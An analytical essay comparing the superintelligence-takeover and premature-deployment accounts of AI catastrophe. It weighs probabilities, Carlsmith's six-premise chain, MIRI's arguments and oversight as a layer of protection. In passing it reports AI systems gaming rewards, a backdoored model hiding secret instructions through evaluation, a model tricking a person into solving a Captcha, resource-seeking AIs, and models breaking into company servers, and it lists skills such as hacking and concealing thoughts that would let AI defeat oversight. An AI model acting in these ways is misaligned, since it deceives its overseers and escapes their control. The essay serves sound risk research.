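# Superintelligence takeover or premature deployment: two accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and what each implies for research and policy

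## What it means to call one route to catastrophe the main one

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. In the takeover account, the main route is that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, pursues goals nobody intended and gains control over humanity. In the premature-deployment account, the main route is that companies, governments and ordinary users widely adopt AI and give it access to the world before anyone understands how it behaves, and its failures then cause harm. This AI need not be superhuman.

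Both accounts have been in public debate for years. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a catalogue from the research group AI Impacts, describes a future controlled by malign AI agents as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario. The scientist and author Gary Marcus stated the premature deployment account early and plainly in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a March 2023 essay. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals people at almost all cognitive tasks.) Marcus feared "mediocre" AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, and saw no immediate prospect of machines that rapidly improve themselves.

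Much of the disagreement depends on what "main" means, and the word has at least four possible meanings here. Writers also use several other terms in the debate differently, and those need to be defined first.

### The terms of the disagreement

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as millions of deaths or the collapse of essential systems. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, so a permanent dystopia would count even if it killed nobody. The Black Death was a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts its death toll at 200 million.

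Other definitions set the threshold much lower or much higher than these. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, a number a bad train crash can reach, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted an event as existential only if humanity died out or collapsed so far that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. By that standard, an AI that seized power permanently but kept a large and prosperous human population alive would not have caused an existential catastrophe. Probabilities given under such different definitions cannot be compared. The Forecasting Research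 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* avoided the problem by asking its panel separate questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and about a smaller AI harm event.

A threat model is a stated chain of causes by which AI could lead to a catastrophe. In computer security, the phrase usually means a search for weak points that an attacker could exploit. Stating the chain lets critics dispute each step separately and lets the author estimate its probability. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises how the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the takeover argument into six claims, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them to reach about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Six claims at 60% each would give roughly the same figure, so a chain can look plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall.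 The review also gives two reasons why such an estimate may be too low: some disasters would bypass the chain, and people hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, also includes AI that only matches the highest human performance across important domains, though it acknowledges that the term has no fully agreed definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill before the US Congress, sets a lower bar. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which the strongest models of 2026 arguably do already, and any system able to plan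 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If the bar is low enough, every disaster that a current model causes counts as a superintelligence disaster, and the two accounts can no longer be told apart.

Misalignment is an AI's tendency to act towards ends that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, point out that the intentions in question may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI could therefore do what its owner intends and still be misaligned with everyone else. An AI can also cause harm by mistake, without having a wrong goal, as when it misreads a gauge and shuts down a power station. The takeover account requires misalignment. Mistakes are enough for the premature-deployment account, though misaligned behaviour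 in a moderately capable system would fit it too. Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions", so their classification does not by itself separate the two accounts.

Access is what an AI system can affect directly, such as accounts, software, money, machines and people. Marcus based his case on the point that access can vary independently of intelligence. He wrote that the critical variable is "not intelligence but power, which often caches out as access", and gave the example of a fool with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world with only modest intelligence.

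Developers can grant access well before the public hears of a model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, while public deployment makes the model available to people outside. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models are released after internal use while others never leave the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes several ways internal use can be riskier than public release. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. A public chatbot usually has no such powers over its maker's computers. Premature deployment can therefore happen entirely inside a company, and so can the early stages of a takeover. California's law uses "deploy" only for making a model available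 to third parties, but it also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Four meanings of "main"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Routes to catastrophe can be ranked by probability alone or by probability and severity together. They can also be ranked by when they might happen, or by how useful extra effort to prevent them would be.

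Suppose there are only two routes to catastrophe. An accident with widely deployed AI has a 20% chance of happening and would kill one million people. A takeover has a 2% chance and would kill all eight billion. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Meaning of "main" | Accident | Takeover | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 20% | 2% | Accident |
| Greatest expected harm | 20% × 1 million = 200,000 deaths | 2% × 8 billion = 160 million deaths | Takeover |
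| Comes first | 2030 | 2045 | Accident |
| Extra effort helps most | A fixed budget cuts the chance to 10% and averts 100,000 expected deaths | The same budget cuts the chance to 1.999% and averts 80,000 expected deaths | Accident |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In the example, the accident is ten times as likely as the takeover, yet the takeover's expected harm is 800 times as great. The expected harms would be equal if the accident killed 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, or if the chance of takeover fell to one in 40,000. Anyone who says that premature deployment carries the greatest expected harm must therefore argue either that accidents could grow to roughly that size, perhaps because many systems share one faulty model, or that takeover is very improbable.

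The second argument is harder to make than it may appear. AI Impacts lists the usual grounds for it: human extinction is a rare kind of event, the reasoning that predicts it is not rigorous, and nobody has tested that style of reasoning empirically. These are good reasons to distrust a confident forecast of doom, but weaker reasons to accept a probability as small and exact as one in 40,000. The sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited gave a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe of any sort by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, that probability would mean 9.6 million expected deaths, 48 times the toll of the invented accident.

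Yet expected harm also has a weakness as a measure. When one outcome is eight thousand times as deadly as another, the ranking depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure, and a person who mistrusts such numbers may reasonably prefer to start from failures that have already occurred. Likelihood and expected harm can also conflict in one person's judgement. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein rates disaster from a misaligned superintelligence as improbable, but thinks it worth taking seriously because it could be very severe.

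Timing matters because an early disaster can change the odds of a later one. Sohl-Dickstein asks how each risk would affect society's ability to handle the risks that follow. If the hypothetical accident damaged governments and research institutions enough to raise the chance of takeover by one percentage point, it would add 16 million expected deaths (20% × 1% × 8 billion), eighty times the accident's direct toll. An accident might instead lower the chance of takeover by serving as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a danger in time to act on it. Marcus hoped for something similar when he called current language models a dress rehearsal for later, less controllable machines.

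A danger that lies years ahead may also be urgent if the only chance to prevent it comes early, so the most urgent danger is not necessarily the one that would come first. The World Internet Conference judges urgency by the harm already under way, how fast it spreads and the time left to intervene, and judges potential consequences separately. It considers misuse, false information and failures in critical systems most urgent at present, and the likelihood of catastrophic and existential harm uncertain.

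The bottom row of the table shows that the largest danger isn't necessarily the best place to put extra money or researchers, because extra effort may do little to reduce it. The best choice may also differ from person to person. Sohl-Dickstein's criteria include "comparative advantage", meaning the skills or resources that give someone unusual leverage over a particular risk. An engineer and a diplomat could therefore agree on every probability and still be right to work on different routes.

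Marcus calls the rank-ordering of risks a red herring. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he points out, and nobody concludes that work on sepsis should stop. "It's not an either/or situation," he writes of present and future AI. He is right that a lesser danger can deserve a great deal of work. But his comparison assumes that society has the resources to treat both diseases, while the World Internet Conference starts from the premise that governance resources and public attention are limited. A ranking can help when two measures compete for the same money or parliamentary time, provided that whoever draws it up says which meaning of "main" they are using.

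### A route's probability and its share of the risk

A route's probability is the chance that a catastrophe will happen that way. Its share is the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, will happen that way. The probability is the share multiplied by the total risk of catastrophe.

Two people can agree on the share and differ enormously on the total. Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.2%, and that both assign three-quarters of it to takeover. They agree that takeover is the main route, but one gives it a 15% chance and the other 0.15%. The opposite can happen as well. A forecaster who puts the total at 10% and takeover's share at a fifth arrives at 2% for takeover; so does one who puts the total at 2.5% and the share at four-fifths. Their estimates for takeover are identical, and they disagree about which route is the main one. (All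 these figures are invented.)

Careful people do differ this much about the total risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, more than a 160-fold difference. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong and how badly.

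In practice, each route's share of the risk may matter more than the total, because the share determines what to spend money on, while the total mainly determines how much to spend. One of the sceptics remarked that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. That seems right for cheap precautions but doubtful for expensive ones, since a government might reasonably halt a whole industry over a 25% risk but hesitate at 1%.

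Giving each route a share of the risk also assumes that each catastrophe belongs to only one route, but real events may involve both. Rosenberg and colleagues had to word their long-term outcomes so that no two could be true together. Sohl-Dickstein warns against treating the scenarios he fears as competing, because he expects versions of many of them to happen at once. If a company hurriedly gave a superintelligence control of its computers, and the system used them to seize power, each account would describe part of what happened. A rough test is whether a less capable AI with the same access would have failed just as disastrously. If so, the event counts towards the premature deployment account; if not, it counts towards the takeover account.

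The two accounts also do not cover every route to catastrophe. People could deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by engineering a pathogen; rival states could end up in an automated war; and a small group could use AI to seize power over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss all three. These routes matter here only where they overlap with one of the two accounts, as when an army fields weapons whose failures it does not understand, or when a would-be dictator relies on a superintelligence that then keeps the power for itself.

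## The takeover account, premise by premise

Defenders of the takeover account present it as a chain of claims. They divide the chain in different ways, but between them they rely on six:

1. Developers will build AI far more capable than any human.
2. That AI will pursue goals persistently.
3. Training will not reliably give it the goals its developers intend.
4. Most goals will give it reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
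5. Its abilities will be enough to defeat human resistance.
6. The first serious failure may leave humanity no second attempt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, later based his estimate of about 5% on a version of it. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expresses far more confidence. MIRI has worked on the technical side of the question for two decades, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *The Problem*, made the same case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

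MIRI's argument concerns superintelligence, while Carlsmith's requires only an AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power would help it carry them out. An AI could meet those conditions well before it exceeded people at nearly everything, so the takeover account can still hold even if superintelligence proves harder to build than MIRI expects.

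### Developers will build AI far more capable than any human

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge a computer by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

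Feedback is a further reason, because AI that can do AI research can help build better AI, which can then do the research faster. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help. Carlsmith made little use of this idea in 2021, but by late 2026 there were measurements of how far the feedback had progressed.

Favaro and Clark (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, report that engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The real gain is probably smaller, since AI makes code easy to produce and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The length of the tasks that models can finish alone is better evidence. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later Claude Opus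 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours, 180 times as long. In engineering, Claude still needed people to supply the goal, but no longer the method. In research, it could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Favaro and Clark add that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

In November 2026 METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it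 "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, each calendar year would yield two years of progress at the old rate, which would not by itself bring superintelligence soon. The most alarming forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's worth of progress at the old rate doubles the pace again. The next year's worth would take six months, the one after it three months, and the one after that six weeks, so the whole infinite series would fit into twelve months. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation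 implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. Real research would run short of something, perhaps chips or electricity, before the series ended, but it is unclear whether that would happen before or after AI had far surpassed human ability.

Critics can no longer rest their case on slow progress, but they can still question whether intelligence is a single quantity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe this doubt in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical study of how humanity might escape destruction by AI. Learning, reasoning and creativity may not add up to one magnitude, so AI could beat people at many separate tasks without being more intelligent overall. They answer that the danger does not require superintelligence, because millions of AIs of roughly human ability, in control of much of the economy and its weapons, could also end up in a destructive conflict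 with people. This answer makes the takeover account less distinct, because AI of ordinary ability that people have put in charge of weapons is close to what the premature-deployment account describes.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology leaders promote the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe. Superintelligence will indeed arrive only if people decide to build it. MIRI agrees, which is why it wants governments to halt the work. But some people who expect superintelligence soon are not selling it. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. His October 2026 essay for Time, *We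 Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and calls for a pause in development. He does not claim that this figure is precise, and it should not be treated as a measurement, because it mostly reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open.

### It will pursue goals persistently

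In this argument, a goal is a pattern in behaviour, so an AI can have one without feelings or desires. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that keeps steering towards a win and changes tactics when its opponent blocks it. Long real-world tasks go wrong repeatedly, and only a system that keeps returning to the objective will finish them. MIRI therefore regards skill at long tasks and goal-oriented behaviour as essentially the same thing. Companies have a commercial reason to train for this skill, and the rise from four-minute to 12-hour tasks suggests that they are succeeding.

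But Stockfish also shows that persistence can be narrow. It tries hard to win a single game but does nothing to obtain a faster computer or prevent its owner from closing the program. An AI might similarly work on a software fault for 12 hours and then stop, with no aim that outlasts the job. Carlsmith discussed short-term objectives as a possible safeguard, because an AI with little time to use power has less reason to acquire it. He also gave a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build AI that plans and understands power, for instance because collections of specialised programs might do the work instead.

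Defenders of the takeover account reply that customers want AI to do longer jobs. A company that asks an AI to run a research programme for a year needs it to keep pursuing the same objective throughout, among people who may get in the way. Stockfish does not interfere with its owner because it models only a chessboard. Researchers have begun to test whether advanced AI will fail more often by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by erring at random.

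### Training will not reliably give it the goals its developers intend

Developers train a modern AI by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what goals result. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this can go wrong.

The score may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. When researchers rewarded an AI in a simulated boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. When people rated an AI's attempts to grasp an object, it learned to move its hand so that it only seemed to grasp the object. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* argues more generally that human judges are often misinformed or confused, so they will sometimes penalise an accurate answer and reward one that deceives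 them.

The other difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect score, is that many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose an AI trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. It may learn to look for exits or for green arrows, and its developers will find out which only when they move the arrow. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes the general point that good behaviour leaves many features of a goal undetermined. MIRI calls the two difficulties outer and inner alignment, and thinks the inner one is more fundamental.

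Carlsmith nevertheless gave only a 40% chance that building AI that would not seek power would be much harder than building AI that would seek it but still looked attractive to deploy. Developers need an AI that refrains from seizing power in the situations it encounters, not one that fully shares human values, and they can penalise visible attempts to gain power very heavily in training. Testing should expose many faults before release, and no company wants a product that might act against it.

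The weak point in this defence is the word "visible". An AI that understands its position has reason to behave well while people are watching, whatever its goals, and MIRI warns that penalising dangerous thoughts may only hide them. It cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions and found that it could keep them secret during evaluation. The result is good evidence that a hidden aim can survive testing, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one, since the researchers planted this one deliberately.

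This premise accounts for much of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and MIRI's. MIRI assumes that techniques that work on today's models will fail on far more capable ones, while Carlsmith thought the problem might turn out not to be "that hard" by the time such AI existed.

### Most goals will give it reason to gain power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to drivers who are going to different places but almost all stop for fuel. Bostrom's book lists five intermediate goals that would help with nearly any final goal, which are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that was merely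 indifferent to people would be dangerous, because people use land, energy and computers that it could use, and might switch it off or build a rival.

The argument may apply even to modest goals. The Future of Life Institute has published the example of an enchanted broom whose only task is to fill one cauldron with water. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it can always use them to become slightly surer. Carlsmith describes a small real case in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The reward depended only on who saw whom, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The experiment shows that training can lead AIs to seek resources even when nobody rewards this directly, although nobody was trying to prevent it.

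The takeover account differs most clearly from the premature-deployment account on this premise. As Carlsmith observes, contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it does not try to prevent the cleanup. A power-seeking AI would work against every attempt to repair the damage, and the more capable it was, the less the usual recovery methods would help.

Some critics object that many intelligent people don't want to rule the world. Carlsmith answers that their circumstances explain much of this. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Other critics say that evolution made humans ambitious and that AI did not evolve that way. But the argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on human history.

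A harder objection concerns the words "most goals". MIRI compares the goals a superintelligence might have to lottery tickets, nearly all of them losing ones for humanity. The comparison works if training picks goals more or less blindly, but developers select for AI that accepts correction, so its goals might come from a small and fairly safe subset of the possible ones. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town over another, but never considers plans that involve seizing power. He doubts that this would be stable, because the AI would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently ignore that fact. Cappelen and colleagues agree that AI does not get its goals at random, but they argue that companies will train AI workers to advance one firm's interests against those of others, and so will build conflict with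 some people into the product.

It is hard to dispute that power is useful for most purposes, but to say that a particular AI will seek it is to predict how that AI plans. Carlsmith broadly accepts this prediction, but he names it as one of the steps where his reasoning is most likely to mislead.

### Its abilities will be enough to defeat human resistance

MIRI asks its readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. They would beat the rest of humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

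But building weapons or factories also takes laboratories, materials and trials, which faster thinking does not necessarily speed up. MIRI concedes that a car a hundred times as fast would not make a shopping trip a hundred times as short, but it expects a fast thinker to plan so well that it needs few tests. Nobody knows how few. Carlsmith gave more weight to such limits. Even if power-seeking AI had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, he put the chance that it would go on to disempower humanity at 40%. People would be fighting back by then, perhaps with trustworthy AI of their own.

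Irving's version of the premise needs no new technology. The Time essay lists four skills that would suffice: hacking, persuading people to act on the AI's behalf, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination among many agents. Companies deliberately train for abilities close to all four. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that by March 2026 Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, reports a September warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The International AI Safety Report, published early in 2026, had found early signs of the relevant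 abilities, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control.

An AI that took over the internet would not yet have defeated humanity, because human workers run the power stations and chip factories on which every AI depends. If it killed those workers before it could replace them, it would destroy itself too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to recognize this and secure its own supplies before acting openly. Doing so would take time and leave traces that people might notice. An AI's dependence on human workers shrinks as companies hand more physical work to machines. How capable an AI must be to take over therefore depends partly on how much access people have already given it, and here the two accounts support each other.

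### The first serious failure may leave no second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, as they did when they investigated aircraft crashes and changed the designs. MIRI argues that this method won't work for superintelligence, because an AI's good conduct when it has no real chance of taking over reveals little about what it would do if it had one. Similarly, watching a candidate wield power in a board game reveals little about whether they would abuse great power in real life. The decisive test happens only once, in the real world, and if the AI fails it, nobody will be able to correct the design.

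Carlsmith thought it quite possible that events would unfold less abruptly. In that case, weaker systems would first steal money or seize computers, people would contain them, and recalls, laws and treaties would follow. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far fewer reactors. If capabilities rose gradually, each generation of AI would give developers practice for the next, and the first system able to take over would come after many that had tried and failed.

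Warning shots of this kind help only if people respond to them and the lessons carry over. Cars and air pollution kill millions of people every year, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, and no government has banned them. A company that pauses to repair a fault may fall behind one that does not. Developers may also train away the behaviour that caused an incident without removing its cause. And if AI research speeds up as METR's findings suggest it could, the time between the first alarming failure and the first unstoppable one may be too short to negotiate a treaty. According to interviewer Reed (2026), Irving expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Irving also says that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' safety plans will work.

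This premise is unusually hard to test, because a believer can read a run of minor incidents as a sign of what is coming and a quiet period as a sign that AI has learned to wait. The premise is also modest, since it is only that the first serious failure *may* be final. It removes the usual reason for confidence that people would recover from a takeover, but it does not make a takeover more likely to begin.

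### Multiplying the probabilities

Carlsmith drew the lines between his six premises in slightly different places, and gave them these probabilities for 2070.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands power and excels at tasks that bring it becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
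| AI that would not seek power is much harder to build than AI that would but looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. When he used low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

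The recent evidence on AI research bears on the first premise. If that premise became certain and everything else in the table stayed the same, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. To get above 10%, a reader would also have to be more pessimistic about developers' incentives, the difficulty of alignment or humanity's ability to recover. Fast progress in AI may be a reason for such pessimism, because it leaves less time to deal with these problems, but that would need a separate argument.

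The number of premises also matters, because people hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 73% for an argument with three premises, 53% with six and 35% with ten, even when these are the same argument split into more steps. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his six premises into three. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, treating an AI's awareness that it is an AI, and of whether it is in training or in use, as a separate precondition. Very short arguments have the opposite problem, since one premise can hide several doubtful steps.

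Dependence between the premises causes more trouble. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, but people find that hard to do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be difficult or easy, and each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is difficult and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true chance that all six hold is about 27%, roughly 17 times as high, because the truth of the first few is strong evidence that alignment is difficult and that the rest hold too.

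By the same arithmetic, the highest estimates require high confidence in the premises. A 90% chance of catastrophe from six premises requires an average probability of more than 98% for each, and Irving's 50% requires about 89%. MIRI would probably reject the idea that the argument fails if any one premise is false. It believes that many different paths lead to the same outcome, so the outcome doesn't depend on one particular version of a premise being true.

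### Which premise fails if humanity survives

Cappelen and colleagues ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, rather than asking critics to find a flaw in a story of destruction. They reduce the argument to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They find four main ways in which one or the other could fail.

| Survival story | Claim that fails | Main difficulty |
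|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | Developers will build far more capable AI | Progress is rapid, and AI can help to improve AI |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Developers will build far more capable AI | Each competitor gains by carrying on |
| Alignment: the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy people | The AI's goals will bring it into conflict with people | AI and humans compete for resources and control |
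| Oversight: people detect dangerous AI and disable it | The AI can defeat human resistance | Small risks add up over a long period |

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, and destruction follows only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. A person who is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will hold must still be 75% sure of alignment or oversight to get the chance of destruction down to 5%. They conclude that only unreasonable confidence in several of the stories could make the risk negligible.

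Their reversal is useful because it makes optimists say what they are relying on. Someone can rely only on oversight if they expect AI to improve quickly, think an international ban is hopeless and doubt that anyone can read an AI's goals. But the method has the same weakness as Carlsmith's. Dividing an argument for doom into more premises tends to lower the estimate, and so does adding more ways to survive. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut 6.25% to about 3%. That 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5% only by coincidence. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include destruction by terrorists who use AI, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070 and counted only AI that seeks power for itself.

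Their case against oversight depends mostly on the length of the period. A system of checks with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years, but only about a 5% chance within fifty. Even if oversight is a poor permanent solution, it could therefore be a good temporary one if people used the time to solve alignment.

Cappelen and colleagues also describe a conflict between routes to safety. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts the research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They recommend preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions. They do not claim that people should let accidents happen, and such a policy would be hard to defend with only a guess about how people would respond.

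### Why the danger begins before release

The six claims at the start can all hold before an AI has any customers. Training gives an AI its abilities and goals, and a reason to gain power applies as soon as the AI can act on it. For a developer's strongest model, that probably happens while the model is being used inside the company. Carlsmith's premises refer to deployed systems, but internal deployment can satisfy them. MIRI places the danger at least as early. It likens superintelligence to a bomb that kills its maker and everyone else at an unpredictable time, so building one is the fatal step, regardless of who builds it or what they plan to do with it.

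The automation of AI research strengthens this part of the account. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate that research. An AI that does research must be able to write and run code, and if research were fully automated, it would train the models that replace it. A misaligned AI could in principle pass its goals on to its successors or weaken the tools that monitor them. Favaro and Clark accept that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control, and that securing and monitoring models would then matter much more.

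Keeping a model inside the company has real advantages. The company can watch it more closely on its own computers than it can watch millions of copies in use around the world, and it can cut the connection to the internet. MIRI answers that a perfectly isolated AI would be safe but useless, and that companies build AI to use it. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* adds that a powerful AI could probably escape containment at realistic levels of security. An incident in July 2026 gave some support to this worry. Veiga reports that the models that broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during testing included one that OpenAI had not yet released.

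In the takeover account, a sufficiently capable AI obtains access that nobody meant it to have, so withholding a model from the public would leave much of the danger in place. This differs from the premature-deployment account, in which people give AI its access and can reduce the danger by giving it less.

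## The premature-deployment account, premise by premise

When Marcus wrote *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023, the start-up Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to connect language models to practically every kind of software. Marcus thought that models such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up far too often to be connected in this way. He called the danger "MAI risk", short for mediocre AI, and said it depended on how many people use the software and how much access it has to the world.

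The harm an AI system can do depends on what it has access to as well as how intelligent it is. A brilliant model whose only output is text for one careful reader can do little direct harm, while a crude program that controls the valves of a chemical plant could poison a town. Access can also grow faster than intelligence. A developer may need months to train a better model, but a customer can connect an existing one to a bank account in minutes. The two are not fully independent, though, because a capable AI can sometimes obtain access for itself. Marcus mentions a language model that OpenAI had observed tricking a person into solving a Captcha, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

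Marcus took that episode as a warning about what criminals could do with such a model, and the mass deaths he fears would come mostly from deliberate misuse, not accident. In his worst case, terrorists' use of AI, perhaps alongside mass propaganda, leads to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He thought a great many people could die, though perhaps not everyone, and said he had no idea how likely this was. Marcus supplies the account's central idea, which is access, but he rejects a choice between present and future AI and does not claim that premature deployment is the main route to catastrophe.

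A version that does make this claim needs a path on which the AI's own failures do the damage. It rests on five premises:

1. People adopt AI systems faster than they learn how the systems fail.
2. They give the systems access to things that matter.
3. The failures are correlated, so many systems fail together.
4. The harm spreads before people can intervene.
5. Withdrawing the systems is hard once others depend on them.

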